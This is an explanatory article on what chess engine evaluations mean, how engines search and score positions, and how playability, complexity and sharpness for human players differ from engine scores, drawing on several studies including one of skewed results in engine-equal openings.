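# Chess after engines: computer evaluations and the positions people can play

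## What a chess engine computes

A chess engine is a program that searches chess positions and recommends moves. Engines have been stronger than any human player for about two decades. They run on an ordinary phone, and serious players use them to work out openings before a game and to find their own mistakes after it. An engine also displays a number called the evaluation, which is positive when White stands better and negative when Black does. The unit is the centipawn, nominally a hundredth of a pawn, and an advantage of 100 centipawns for White appears as +1.00. The evaluation is roughly a forecast of how the game would go between two engines, though spectators tend to read it as a judgment of who is winning. A game between two people from the same position may go quite differently.

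In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. According to Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, the engines of that period combined human chess knowledge with enormous calculation. Masters explained what pieces and pawn structures were worth, programmers wrote this down as rules, and the machine applied the rules to millions of positions a turn, where a grandmaster might consider a hundred. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind produced AlphaZero, which had no such rules. It started from random moves and learned to evaluate positions by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built the same way, overtook the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves per minute. The volunteers who maintain Stockfish, a free engine, then added their own neural network in version 12 (2020),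 which gained about 130 rating points according to Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. Stockfish has been the leading engine ever since.

It is hard to say how far ahead of human players engines are now. Players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d, the weaker player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw 0.5, a loss 0) is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). *FIDE ratings* (ChessBase, 2026) shows Magnus Carlsen leading the human list in December 2026 with 2804. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), a list of engine ratings posted in February, puts Stockfish 18 at 3612. A gap of 808 points would leave Carlsen with about one point from a hundred games, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

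That figure is unreliable because a rating only compares players within one pool, and the engine lists contain no people. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the same Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one form of chess with a shuffled starting position and at 4093 in another. Stockfish's developers consider a rating on the human scale almost impossible to establish, because a person would first have to score a few draws and wins against the program. Their older estimate gives a better sense of the gap. They thought Stockfish 11, the last version without a neural network, could play with a thousandth of the human champion's thinking time and still hold its own.

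### Searching and evaluating

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon divided the problem of choosing a chess move into search and evaluation, and the division has lasted. Search generates moves, replies to them, and replies to those replies. Evaluation assigns a number to each position where the search stops. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, point out that even AlphaZero, which learned nearly everything else, kept an explicit search.

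The basic form of search goes by the name of minimax. Suppose White has only two candidate moves and Black has two replies to each. The engine plays out all four sequences and evaluates the position at the end of each one:

| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a pawn | Defends | +1.20 |
| Takes a pawn | Counterattacks | −0.40 |
| Develops a knight | Castles | +0.30 |
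| Develops a knight | Advances a pawn | +0.50 |

The engine now works backwards. Black wants the lowest number, so Black answers the pawn capture with a counterattack, which makes the capture worth −0.40. Black answers the knight move by castling, which makes the knight move worth +0.30. White wants the highest number, so White develops the knight. The engine displays +0.30 with the sequence "knight move, castles". This sequence, called the principal variation, consists of the best moves for both sides, and the evaluation is based on it.

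The two replies to the capture average +0.40, and so do the two replies to the knight move. If Black chose replies at random, White would have the same prospects after either move. Minimax does not use these averages. The +1.20 that White would get if Black merely defended does not affect the result, and this would be true even if nine players in ten missed the counterattack.

After searching to a depth of two plies (a ply is a move by one side), the engine starts again at three. Suppose the extra ply reveals a check that wins a piece in the line with the counterattack, so that the −0.40 becomes +3.00 while the other three numbers stay the same. Black's better reply to the capture is now to defend, which makes the capture worth +1.20, so the engine recommends the capture instead of the knight move. The displayed evaluation jumps from +0.30 to +1.20 although the position on the board has not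 changed.

A complete search of this kind soon takes too long. White has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later, and Stockfish's developers put the practical limit at eight plies, perhaps ten, even at millions of positions per second. Engines therefore prune the search. They can skip some lines without affecting which move they choose. Suppose the engine has already evaluated the knight move at +0.30. If it then finds, at depth two, that Black can answer the capture with a counterattack that brings the evaluation to −0.40, it can reject the capture without examining Black's other reply. Other pruning can miss good moves, because the engine drops moves that look poor or searches them less deeply. It uses the time saved to examine checks and other forcing moves.

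The developers measure how heavily an engine prunes by calculating the average number of moves per ply that would produce the number of positions it searched. For Stockfish 15.1 at high depths, this average is about 1.5. At that rate, a 50-ply search covers some 640 million positions, which a fast computer can get through in minutes. With 30 moves per ply, the number of positions would have 74 digits. Pruning can also make Stockfish overlook a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

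The way engines evaluate the position at the end of each line has changed more than the way they search. Deep Blue's generation added up material and positional bonuses. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had already scored. Such a network's score is a learned guess at how well the game will turn out, and it is now only loosely related to the value of an actual pawn.

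### The value under perfect play

Chess is a game of complete information, meaning both players can see everything relevant on the board. Every position therefore has a game-theoretic value, which is the result that perfect play by both sides would bring: a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. An evaluation of +0.30 is none of these results, so it is not a game-theoretic value, and that would remain true even if engines became far stronger.

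Nobody has proved whether the starting position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. Elon Musk wrote in September 2026 that chess "will be fully solved one day". In *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, Dornbusch (2026) agreed with Musk that few legal moves are worth considering, but objected to his loose use of "solved", which in game theory requires the result from the initial position to be determined mathematically. A draw is the obvious guess, because top engines of similar strength draw almost every game they start from a balanced opening. These draws aren't proof, since two engines that missed the same win would also draw.

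The values of positions with few pieces are known. An endgame tablebase is a file that lists them, and the program that builds it works backwards from the end of the game. It begins with every possible checkmate. A position is a win if the side to move can reach a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and a loss if every legal move gives the opponent a position already marked as won. The program repeats these two rules until they mark no new positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Since a capture leads to an ending with one fewer piece, the builders have to finish the smaller tables first.

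In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced on the chess website Lichess that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free tablebase for all endings with seven pieces, including kings. Seven pieces allow about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions. An eighth piece multiplies that by roughly 90, and a game starts with 32. Lichess' *Op1*, a set of tables from February 2026, covers only the eight-piece endings in which a white and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, so the builders can leave out most of the tables they would otherwise need. These endings are 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, and their tables take up 63 tebibytes. The builders say the complete eight-piece set is "not on the horizon".

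A tablebase settles disputes about the positions it covers. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, Black had an only move (the single move that keeps a position's game-theoretic value) on move 66, a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts needed about thirty years to show convincingly that only this retreat would have drawn. The new tables give the answer at once. They also confirm that Tigran Petrosian had a winning position in a 1976 game against Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw, though the win is tricky to find even with an engine running.

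Stockfish uses a separate range of numbers for tablebase results. When it finds a forced line into a won tablebase ending, it shows 200.00 minus 0.01 for each ply needed to get there, so 199.50 means the ending is 50 plies, or 25 moves, away. Apart from these scores and announcements of forced mate, the evaluations a player sees are estimates. They change with search depth and differ between engines, and the scale itself also changes.

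### From centipawns to chances

A player who reads +1.00 will want to know how often White wins from there, and the answer depends on who is playing. Lichess converts Stockfish's evaluations with a formula fitted to games between players rated 2300 on its own site:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × cp)) − 1)

Here cp is the evaluation in centipawns. For +1.00, cp is 100 and the exponential term is exp(−0.368), or 0.692. Dividing 2 by 1.692 gives 1.182. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 50 and adding 50 gives 59.1%. Despite its name, the figure is best read as an expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, because the formula returns 50% for a level position, where a draw is possible.

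An advantage of one pawn thus adds nine percentage points to these players' Win%, which is less than most people would expect. The curve flattens towards the ends. A mistake that takes a player from 0.00 to −3.00 lowers Win% by 25 points, while one that takes a player from +9.00 to +6.00 lowers it by 6, although both lose 300 centipawns. Lichess converts centipawns to Win% because the effect of the same centipawn loss depends on the evaluation before the mistake.

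Grandmasters hold on to an advantage better. For *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the blogger jk_182 took about 4,500 recent tournament games, kept those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points, and fitted the same type of curve. The constant was 0.007545, about double Lichess's, which gives an expected score of 68% at +1.00. Even grandmasters sometimes fail to win won games, and from about +3.00 upwards this curve overestimates their scores, so jk_182 replaced it with a flatter one.

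Stockfish's own scale has nothing to do with people. In November 2022, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) documents, the developers tied the unit to results: +1.00 now means that Stockfish, playing against itself, has a 50% chance of winning from the position. The other half of the games are almost all draws, so the expected score at +1.00 is about 75%. The definition still holds, but its calibration shifts. The latest refit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), rests on two million games between recent versions of the engine. The typical case fits in one line. With e for the evaluation in pawns,

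chance of a win = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − e) / 0.2))

and the chance of a loss follows by putting −e in place of e. At 0.00 each side wins about 0.7% of the games, and the remaining 98.7% are draws.

The three curves give these expected scores for the side with the advantage:

| Evaluation | Lichess players around 2300 | Grandmasters (jk_182's first curve) | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
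| +0.50 | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 59% | 68% | 75% |
| +2.00 | 68% | 82% | over 99% |

In games between engines, the expected score rises almost entirely within a narrow range of evaluations around +1.00. An advantage of half a pawn is worth very little because the defending engine holds the draw, while an advantage of two pawns decides the game. In games between people, the expected score rises more gradually and keeps rising at higher evaluations. A grandmaster playing another grandmaster scores better from +0.50 than Stockfish does against another engine, because the human opponent may make a mistake, but scores considerably worse from +2.00.

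The columns match only roughly because they come from different versions of Stockfish. The September refit changed the display, so a position that used to show +0.78 now shows about +1.00, though the engine plays exactly as it did before. With the new number, Lichess's formula gives White a 59% chance in that position, up from 57%.

### A fortress, and two positions with the same score

All these curves are averages over many positions, so they can be accurate for a class of positions but badly wrong for one position in it. The standard example is the fortress, in which one side is far behind in material but the other side cannot break through.

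A small fortress that club players learn early shows the mechanism. White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file. Black has only a king, on h8, where the pawn would have to promote. That corner is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it. Black moves the king between the corner and the squares next to it, and if White takes those squares away, the game is drawn by stalemate.

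A simple engine might evaluate the position by counting material, with 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn. At every depth White can find a line that keeps both, so the line ends at +4.00 and minimax carries that value back to the starting position. Lichess's formula converts it to 81% for White, and on Stockfish's scale a genuine +4.00 means a practically certain win. The position is actually a draw, but search alone finds this only when its lines are at least a hundred plies long, enough to reach the fifty-move rule. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

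A tablebase can settle this example because it has only four pieces, but it can't help in a middlegame where the pawns are locked across the whole board and the side with an extra rook has no open file for it. A neural network may have learned to give such positions lower evaluations, but its training may not have included anything like the one on the board. As a rule of thumb, experienced players let the engine run and watch the evaluation. If the advantage is really winning, the number usually rises as the search deepens and the engine finds ways to win more material. In a fortress, it tends to stay around +4.00 however long the engine runs. This test is useful but not conclusive, because some real wins are very slow.

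The number can also be accurate and still leave out what a player needs to know. Suppose White's expected score is 0.60 in two positions. In the first, White wins 20 games in a hundred and draws the other 80. In the second, White wins 60, loses 40 and never draws. Early versions of Leela gave both positions the same evaluation because they predicted only the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, as AlphaZero did. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. Most programs that displayed the analysis at that time could show only centipawns, so their users did not see these separate chances.

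Stockfish can also display the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which depend on more than the evaluation. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, notes that the same centipawn value goes with different shares of wins, draws and losses depending on the material left on the board, so the number doesn't summarise even the engine's own results. According to the constants of the September refit, Stockfish at +0.50 wins about 12 games in a hundred against itself with all the pieces still on the board, but only about 6 with a rook and five pawns on each side. A player who must win would pick the first position, while one who needs only a draw would prefer the second.

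## What makes a position playable

The average score across all positions with the same evaluation is of limited use to a player who faces one position and one opponent. That player needs to know the position's playability, meaning how well a given kind of player will score from it, on average, against a given kind of opponent.

To define this exactly, fix the position, the kind of person playing White and the kind playing Black, including their ratings and the time on their clocks. Playability for White is White's expected score over many games between such people:

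playability = P(White wins) + 0.5 × P(draw)

Playability for Black is one minus this number. Playability can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas the score with best play on both sides could only be the game-theoretic value of 1, 0.5 or 0.

In principle, one can calculate playability by working backwards from finished games, as minimax does, but with a weighted average over the moves in place of the highest or lowest value:

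V(position) = sum over all moves of p(move) × V(position after the move)

Here p(move) is the probability that this kind of player chooses the move. Averaging can change which move is best. In the minimax example above, the knight move ranked above the pawn capture because of Black's counterattack. Suppose that nine opponents in ten miss the counterattack and let White reach +1.20 instead of −0.40. By Lichess's formula, taking the pawn then gives White 0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 46.3%, or 59.4%, while the knight move gives at most 54.6%, so White should take the pawn against these opponents.

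### Five only moves

Suppose an engine scores a position 0.00, but Black must find five moves in a row to draw, each the only one that avoids a loss. If Black finds each move with probability 0.9, Black holds the game with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If White never errs, White wins the other 41% and has an expected score of 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 1, or about 0.70. Players around 2300 on Lichess need an evaluation of about +2.36 to score that well in an average position.

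The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.9 probability that Black finds each move. If the probability is 0.99, Black holds 95% of the time and White scores only 0.52 on average. If it is 0.7, Black holds 17% of the time and White scores 0.92.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that finding one move makes the next no easier to find. Often a single idea, such as walking the king to a safe corner, connects the moves, and a player who sees it will find all five. If the moves were connected that closely, Black would hold 90% of the time and White would score 0.55. In most real defences, White's score is probably between 0.55 and 0.70.

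White can also make mistakes. White might fail to punish one Black mistake in five and draw those games. Alternatively, White might also have to find only moves, one after each of Black's first four, and lose after missing one. Suppose White finds each of these with probability 0.95 and always punishes Black's mistakes. The game reaches Black's k-th only move with probability (0.9 × 0.95)^(k−1), and Black then misses it with probability 0.1. Multiplying these and summing over k from 1 to 5 gives White a 37.5% chance of winning. Both players find every move, and draw, with probability 0.9^5 × 0.95^4, or 48.1%. Black wins the remaining 14.4%. Counting a draw as half a point, White's expected score is 0.375 + 0.241, or about 0.62.

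| White's task, if Black finds each only move with probability 0.9 | White's expected score |
|---|---|
| White never errs | 0.70 |
| White punishes four mistakes in five | 0.66 |
| White must find four only moves, each with probability 0.95 | 0.62 |
| White must find four only moves, each with probability 0.90 | 0.54 |

The engine would show 0.00 in every row. The position in the last row is harder than the one in the first because both players can now lose, but the expected score is almost even.

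### The players, the clock and the side

Endgame tablebases allow a cleaner study of how much the opponent matters, because the theoretical result is known. Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* defines a range of imperfect players for such endings. A player with competence c who is trying to win picks each move with a probability proportional to 1/a^c, where a is the number of moves the win will still take afterwards. If one move leaves a win in 10 and another a win in 20, a player with c = 0 chooses at random, one with c = 1 picks the faster win two times in three, and one with c = 5 picks it 32 times in 33. The defender's rule is the reverse and favours moves that hold out longer. Haworth could then set an imperfect White against an imperfect Black and calculate how far the win should progress, measured by the expected number of moves remaining. Playability is constructed in the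 same way but uses the expected score.

In one queen-against-rook ending, the tablebase rates two of the defender's rook moves as equally good, but which is better in practice depends on the attacker's skill, c. The first makes winning harder for attackers with c below about 6.3, and the second makes it harder for stronger ones.

The grandmaster Walter Browne played queen against rook twice, with the queen, against Belle, a program with a complete table for the ending. Both games began 31 moves from mate or the capture of the rook with best play. Browne drew the first under the fifty-move rule and won the second on the fiftieth move. Belle chose at random between defences that its table rated as equal. It had such a choice four times in the second game, and by Haworth's calculation it picked the harder defence for Browne only once. Haworth thinks better choices might have earned Belle another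 draw, though he estimates that they would have gained only about 0.3 of a move.

The engine Leela can adjust its forecast of wins, draws and losses to both players' Elo ratings, which the user enters (LCZero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). For slower games, its developers suggest adding 50 points for each doubling of the thinking time, so a player with two hours instead of fifteen minutes gets 150 extra points. The adjustment doesn't weaken Leela's search, however, so the forecast can still depend on a defence that neither player would see.

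The evidence about the clock is more direct. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that professionals made worse decisions under greater time pressure, even after allowing for how long each decision took. This is a correlation, and the players may have been short of time because their positions were hard. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) changes only the clock, using a human-move model (a program trained to predict what people will play) on 183,426 positions in which real players were short of time. The model blundered about as often as the players had when given their real clock times, but its blunder rate fell to 9.0% when given comfortable ones. The 9.0% figure is a prediction about people, since nobody replayed the positions with more time. In the five-move example, if time trouble lowers Black's chance of finding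 each move from 0.9 to 0.8, White's expected score rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

Finally, playability depends on which side a person has. If two equal players alternated sides in the five-move position and White never erred, each would average 0.70 with White and 0.30 with Black. The evaluation of 0.00 does not reflect this practical advantage for White.

### Complexity in bits

Complexity is the difficulty of finding good moves, whoever has to find them. It has no direction, so a position can be extremely complex and still give both players the same chances. The physicist Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposed a way to calculate it from engine output. He starts with the gap, the difference in centipawns between the engine's best move and its second-best, and assumes that a player finds the best move with probability

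p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/Δ0))

The parameter Δ0 is roughly the smallest difference between two moves that the player can detect. When the difference is zero, p is 0.5, as if the player were tossing a coin. When it is many times larger than Δ0, p is close to 1. The formula leaves out all moves below the second-best.

Each best move then counts for −log2(p) bits, which comes to one bit for a coin toss and almost nothing for an obvious move. Barthelemy adds up the bits over eight half-moves of the principal variation and calls the total its entropy. The opponent's moves count as well, because a player calculating the line has to foresee them. If all eight gaps are 20 centipawns, the results are as follows:

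| Player | Δ0 | p for each half-move | Total bits | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0.88 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Intermediate | 50 | 0.60 | 5.9 | 1.7% |
| Beginner | 100 | 0.55 | 6.9 | 0.8% |

The values of Δ0 are rough. Barthelemy took their order of magnitude from *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024), which compared games from world and European championships with Lichess games between players averaging below 1500. When the gap equals Δ0, the formula gives p = 0.73, meaning that players find the best move about 73% of the time.

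Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He treated 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as a manageable load. The average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game with the beginner's Δ0. It started at around 4 bits with the expert's, then fell, rising again only in long endgames. Variations above 4 bits were concentrated where the evaluation was close to zero for experts, but were common from about −4.00 to +4.00 for the other two groups. About 64% of the positions had evaluations within one pawn of equality. Barthelemy concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because the moves behind them are too hard to find.

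The conclusion is plausible, but the test gives it little support. Barthelemy used positions from games played by some of the world's best players, not beginners, and recalculated the entropy with a larger Δ0, which automatically raises it. He also did not check whether players chose worse moves or scored fewer points in high-entropy positions.

A more serious problem is that the measure can miss the positions where playability and evaluation differ most. In the five-move example every alternative loses, so the gaps are large. If each gap is 300 centipawns, Black's five moves total almost zero bits for an expert and about 0.35 bits for a beginner. The defence is therefore easy by this measure, since the beginner would hold 78% of the time and the expert almost always.

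On average, players find the best move more often when the gap is large. Chacoma and Billoni observed this at both levels. After the opening moves, the eventual winners of championship games found the best move more than 90% of the time when the gap was above average. But many large gaps come from moves that anyone would play, such as recapturing a queen, and a surprising sacrifice can have a gap of the same size.

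*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle generated by an AI system at Google DeepMind. White's only winning move is a rook check that leaves both rooks open to capture. After Black takes one, White ignores the threat to the other and moves the queen back to a corner. Barthelemy's formula would give the puzzle almost no bits, although all three chess experts who reviewed it thought the first move was far from natural or obvious.

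Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), who developed that system, measured the two properties separately in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*. To qualify, a puzzle needed the same large gap between its best move and the second-best. To measure surprise, they compared shallow engine searches with deep ones, on the theory that a shallow search resembles a person's first impression. Only 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles they used for training passed their test for counter-intuitive solutions.

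Ordinary puzzles also vary widely in difficulty. Lichess rates each puzzle as if it were an opponent, according to who solves it. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (Miłosz and Kapusta, 2024) reports an average rating of 1516 and a standard deviation of 543 for 4.2 million puzzles. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1516 would solve about 96% of the puzzles one standard deviation below the average and about 4% of those one standard deviation above it. Longer solutions account for some of this spread, but a large gap doesn't make a move easy.

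The measure has the opposite fault when the gap is small. Chacoma and Billoni show a position in which the engine gives its three best moves +0.37, +0.37 and +0.35. The gap is zero, so the measure assigns the choice a full bit, its maximum, even for an expert, although a player loses almost nothing by picking any of the three. This probably explains part of the experts' peak near equality, where several moves are often about equally good.

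Later that year, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) counted White's and Black's bits separately to show which side faced more complexity. Chess960 is a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. The most complex arrangement in the study had 17.2 bits over the first ten moves by each side, compared with 11.2 for the normal starting position. Those 17.2 bits were split almost equally between White (8.9) and Black (8.3). In other arrangements, the difference between the two sides reached more than 4 bits. This difference correlated only weakly with the engine's evaluation (about 0.15).

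This time Barthelemy also looked at human behaviour, and found that players in 1,000 Lichess games took longer, on average, over positions with more bits. That is some evidence that the measure captures part of what makes a choice hard, but it doesn't show that the side with more bits scores worse.

### Sharp, fragile, familiar and comfortable positions

Players call a position sharp when either side could easily win it. Sharpness describes the spread of results, unlike playability, which describes their average. LCZero illustrates this with two drawn games from the final of an engine championship. In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.00 from move 22 onwards, but until move 50 Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% and gave both sides good winning chances. In the other, Leela predicted a dead draw from early on.

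*Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL*, on the blog ChessEngineLab, turns Leela's win, draw and loss forecasts into a score that increases when both sides are likelier to win. Two positions with evaluations of about −0.50 scored 1.8 and 0.14. In the sharper one, White was a piece and three pawns down, but Black had hardly developed. The forecasts are for games between engines, so a position that is sharp for people may still score low if engines always find the defence.

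A position's fragility depends on how its pieces attack and defend each other. Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, draws an arrow from each piece to every piece it attacks or defends. A piece is central if many of the shortest paths between other pieces run through it, and the fragility of the position is the total centrality of all the pieces under attack. Suppose a white rook attacks a black knight, the knight defends a bishop, and nothing else is on the board. The only path from the rook to the bishop runs through the knight, which gives the knight a centrality of 0.5. The knight is under attack, so the position's fragility is also 0.5.

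In 20,685 games, nearly all by famous players, fragility typically peaked around move 16. Engine evaluations were mostly small before the peak and often large after it, and Barthelemy regards the peak as a turning point. But games tend to become more one-sided as they go on, so splitting them at many other points near move 16 would show a similar difference. The peak sometimes coincides with a famous move, as in the sixteenth game of the 1985 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, but in Nigel Short's 1991 win against Jan Timman it came about 14 moves before Short's celebrated king march. A fragile position can be easy to play. If a central pawn is under attack and both players know the exchanges that follow, capturing it will change the whole position without causing either of them difficulty.

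How playable a position is depends partly on what the player already knows. A Black player who has memorised the first three of the five only moves has to find just two at the board, and holds 81% of the time. This lowers White's expected score from 0.70 to about 0.60 in the same position. Barthelemy finds a similar effect in thinking times. People play opening moves quickly, even though opening positions often have several moves of nearly equal value, which should slow decisions down. He attributes this to memorised theory.

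How comfortable a position feels to the player can be misleading. A king chased across the board by checks is unpleasant to defend, but if there is only one legal reply to each check, the defender cannot make a mistake. A player with a safe king and an obvious plan may feel comfortable even if the plan slowly loses. Still, easy decisions save time for later ones. Park found that in positions Stockfish rated as equal, the side with the worse results also tended to spend longer on its moves.

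## Whether positions an engine calls equal are equal for people

Players with equal ratings do not always score equally from a position that an engine evaluates as equal. Park measured the difference in 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scores within 10 centipawns of zero. The difference is usually small, about two points over a hundred games, but it is consistent across players. Where White does better than expected among one set of players, White tends to do better among others too, and the same goes for Black.

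Park took every second Lichess game from October 2025 and kept the blitz, rapid and classical games in which both players were rated at least 1000, which left 26.4 million. Stockfish then searched 7,465 popular positions to a depth of 28 plies. A position qualified if its final evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and the last three evaluations were within 50 centipawns of each other. About a fifth qualified. These positions all arise within the first ten moves or so, and together they occur 16.1 million times in the data. A short search with Leela also rated all but one of them as roughly equal.

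For each game, Park calculated the score that the players' ratings would predict for White and subtracted it from White's actual score. The average of these differences is the position's skew. If the ratings predict 0.52 and White averages 0.56, the skew is +0.04. The standard Elo formula is unsuitable for this prediction, partly because it gives 0.5 at equal ratings, while White scores 0.515 in blitz, 0.510 in rapid and 0.505 in classical games from these positions. A skew of zero therefore means that White does as well as in the average engine-equal position, which is slightly better than even.

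### Measuring each skew twice

Luck alone can produce skews of this size. White's average score over 1,000 fast games, in which draws are rare, will typically be off by about 0.015. So Park measured every skew twice, with different people. Park randomly assigned each of the 1.14 million accounts to one of two groups and counted only games between members of the same group. This discarded half the data, but no account contributed to both measurements.

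The replication slope is the share of a position's skew in the first group that turns up, on average, in the second. Park first subtracted the average skew of the position's opening. Suppose that in the first group White scores 0.04 better in one position than in the other positions from its opening. A slope of 1 would mean that White should also score 0.04 better there in the second group, while a slope of 0 would mean that the first group's result was luck. The actual slope was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74), so the best guess for the second group would be about 0.028. Park also shuffled the second group's skews among positions from the same opening, and none of 1,000 shuffles gave a slope that high.

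The positions with the largest measured skews in the first group got there partly through luck, which doesn't carry over to new players, so the 31% drop does not mean that the effect itself is 31% weaker for them. Park estimates that about 66% of the variation in the first group's skews is real. That is close to the slope, so the real part seems to carry over almost in full. The slope also rises as the luck averages out, reaching 0.94 for the 150 positions that came up most often.

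Park then repeated the measurement on games from June 2026, having fixed the list of positions and the method before reading the games. The slope between October's skews and June's was 0.90, higher than the earlier 0.69 mainly because Park could use all the games from both months instead of splitting the players. About 14% of the June occurrences came from games in which neither player appeared in the October data, and the slope for these was 1.01. A passing fashion or a few unusual players could hardly produce that result. Weak and strong players also agree to some extent about which positions favour which side. The rank correlation between the skews in games with average ratings below 1500 and those in games with averages of 1800 or more was 0.40, even before correcting for luck.

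### How large the skews are

The median skew, ignoring direction, is about 0.018. White did better than predicted in both groups in 566 positions, and Black did in 671. The other 424 positions favoured White in one group and Black in the other, probably because most of their skews are too small to measure.

Large skews are rare. In 71 positions, or 4%, the skew was at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups. A skew of 0.05 is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage between players of similar strength. Only four positions reached 0.10, and two of those are consecutive in one forced line of the Traxler Counterattack, so they should be counted as one piece of evidence.

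Some of the 71 positions are the kind players would expect, such as one from the Englund Gambit, in which Black offers a pawn on the first move. Others are quiet. Park shows a Giuoco Pianissimo, a Caro-Kann and a queen's pawn opening, all with no tactics in sight and skews of 0.08 to 0.11. Stockfish's evaluation tended to change more between depths in the 71 positions than in others from the same openings, which suggests sharper play. But the gap between the best and second-best moves, on which Barthelemy's entropy measure depends, did not distinguish the two groups.

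Players who think in centipawns can convert a skew with Lichess's Win% formula. Solving it for the evaluation gives

centipawns = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.00368208

where p is 0.5 plus the skew. For the median skew, p is 0.518 and the logarithm is 0.072, which comes to about 20 centipawns. A skew of 0.05 comes to about 54. By this conversion, the players in those 71 positions score as if one side had an advantage of at least half a pawn, although the engine sees almost none.

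These numbers are only illustrative. Lichess's formula describes players around 2300, whereas in about two thirds of Park's occurrences the players' average rating was below 1800. According to *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), the programmer who fitted the formula also used only games with at least eight minutes on the clock, while three quarters of Park's occurrences are from blitz games. Stockfish has also changed its scale since 2022. The other two curves from the first section give quite different conversions:

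| Skew | Lichess's formula | Grandmasters (jk_182's first curve) | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 27 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 54 | 72 |

The players in Park's study seem to have gained less from each centipawn than Lichess's formula implies. Within the study's narrow band of evaluations, one centipawn went with about 0.0005 of extra score, compared with 0.0009 in the formula. At the lower rate, a skew of 0.05 would equal about 94 centipawns. Small engine advantages within the band can't fully explain the skews, since a difference of 8 centipawns would account for a skew of only 0.004.

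### Longer thinks on the worse side

Players also took longer to move when the skew was against them. Park compared the time players spent on their one move from each position, adjusting for move number and time control. In the 71 strongly skewed positions, the side to move took 4.2 seconds on average when the skew was against it and 2.5 seconds when the skew was in its favour. In positions from the same openings with little skew, the average was 3.2 seconds. Long thinks, roughly the slowest tenth of moves, were more than twice as common on the disfavoured side (12.0% against 5.3%).

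When Park compared each player's time with that player's own average, 84% of the effect remained, so it doesn't arise mainly because slow players end up on the worse side more often. The lost time is unlikely to cause the bad results by itself, because a second or so rarely decides a game, but nobody measured how the players used their time later on.

The speed of the favoured side is harder to interpret. A player in a difficult position should slow down, but the opponent has no obvious reason to move faster than usual. The opponent's best move may be easy to see, or the opponent may have memorised the line before the game. If the line was memorised, the skew may come from what the players know rather than from the position.

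### Who chooses the line

Park tested several other ways in which a consistent skew could arise without the position being harder for one side:

| Possible explanation | Park's test | Replication slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Measure each skew in two separate groups | 0.69 |
| Faulty predictions from ratings | Mix games from the same opening between players with similar ratings, so that the exact position no longer matters | 0.05 |
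| The opening as a whole | Leave in the opening's average skew, then subtract it | 0.81, then 0.69 |
| Time control | Use only blitz games, or only rapid | 0.60 and 0.45 |
| Players who regularly beat their predicted scores | Subtract each player's own average | 0.53, down from 0.68 on the same games |

None of these explains most of the skew. The slopes for blitz and rapid are lower mainly because each has fewer games, and after a correction for measurement error both are about 1 or higher. Both do differ from the main result by more than 0.05, the limit Park had set for such checks, and so do four other checks. The evidence that the skews exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 0.69. It is still unclear whether slow games show the skew, because classical games made up less than 1% of the data and their slope of 0.20 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

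Park could not rule out the explanation that people who choose a line may know it better than people who run into it. If White has usually studied a position and Black usually hasn't, White will score better than predicted even if the position is balanced. This will happen in both groups of accounts and in both months, because in every sample the people who steer for the position are the ones who have studied it. Repeating the same kind of test therefore would not rule this explanation out.

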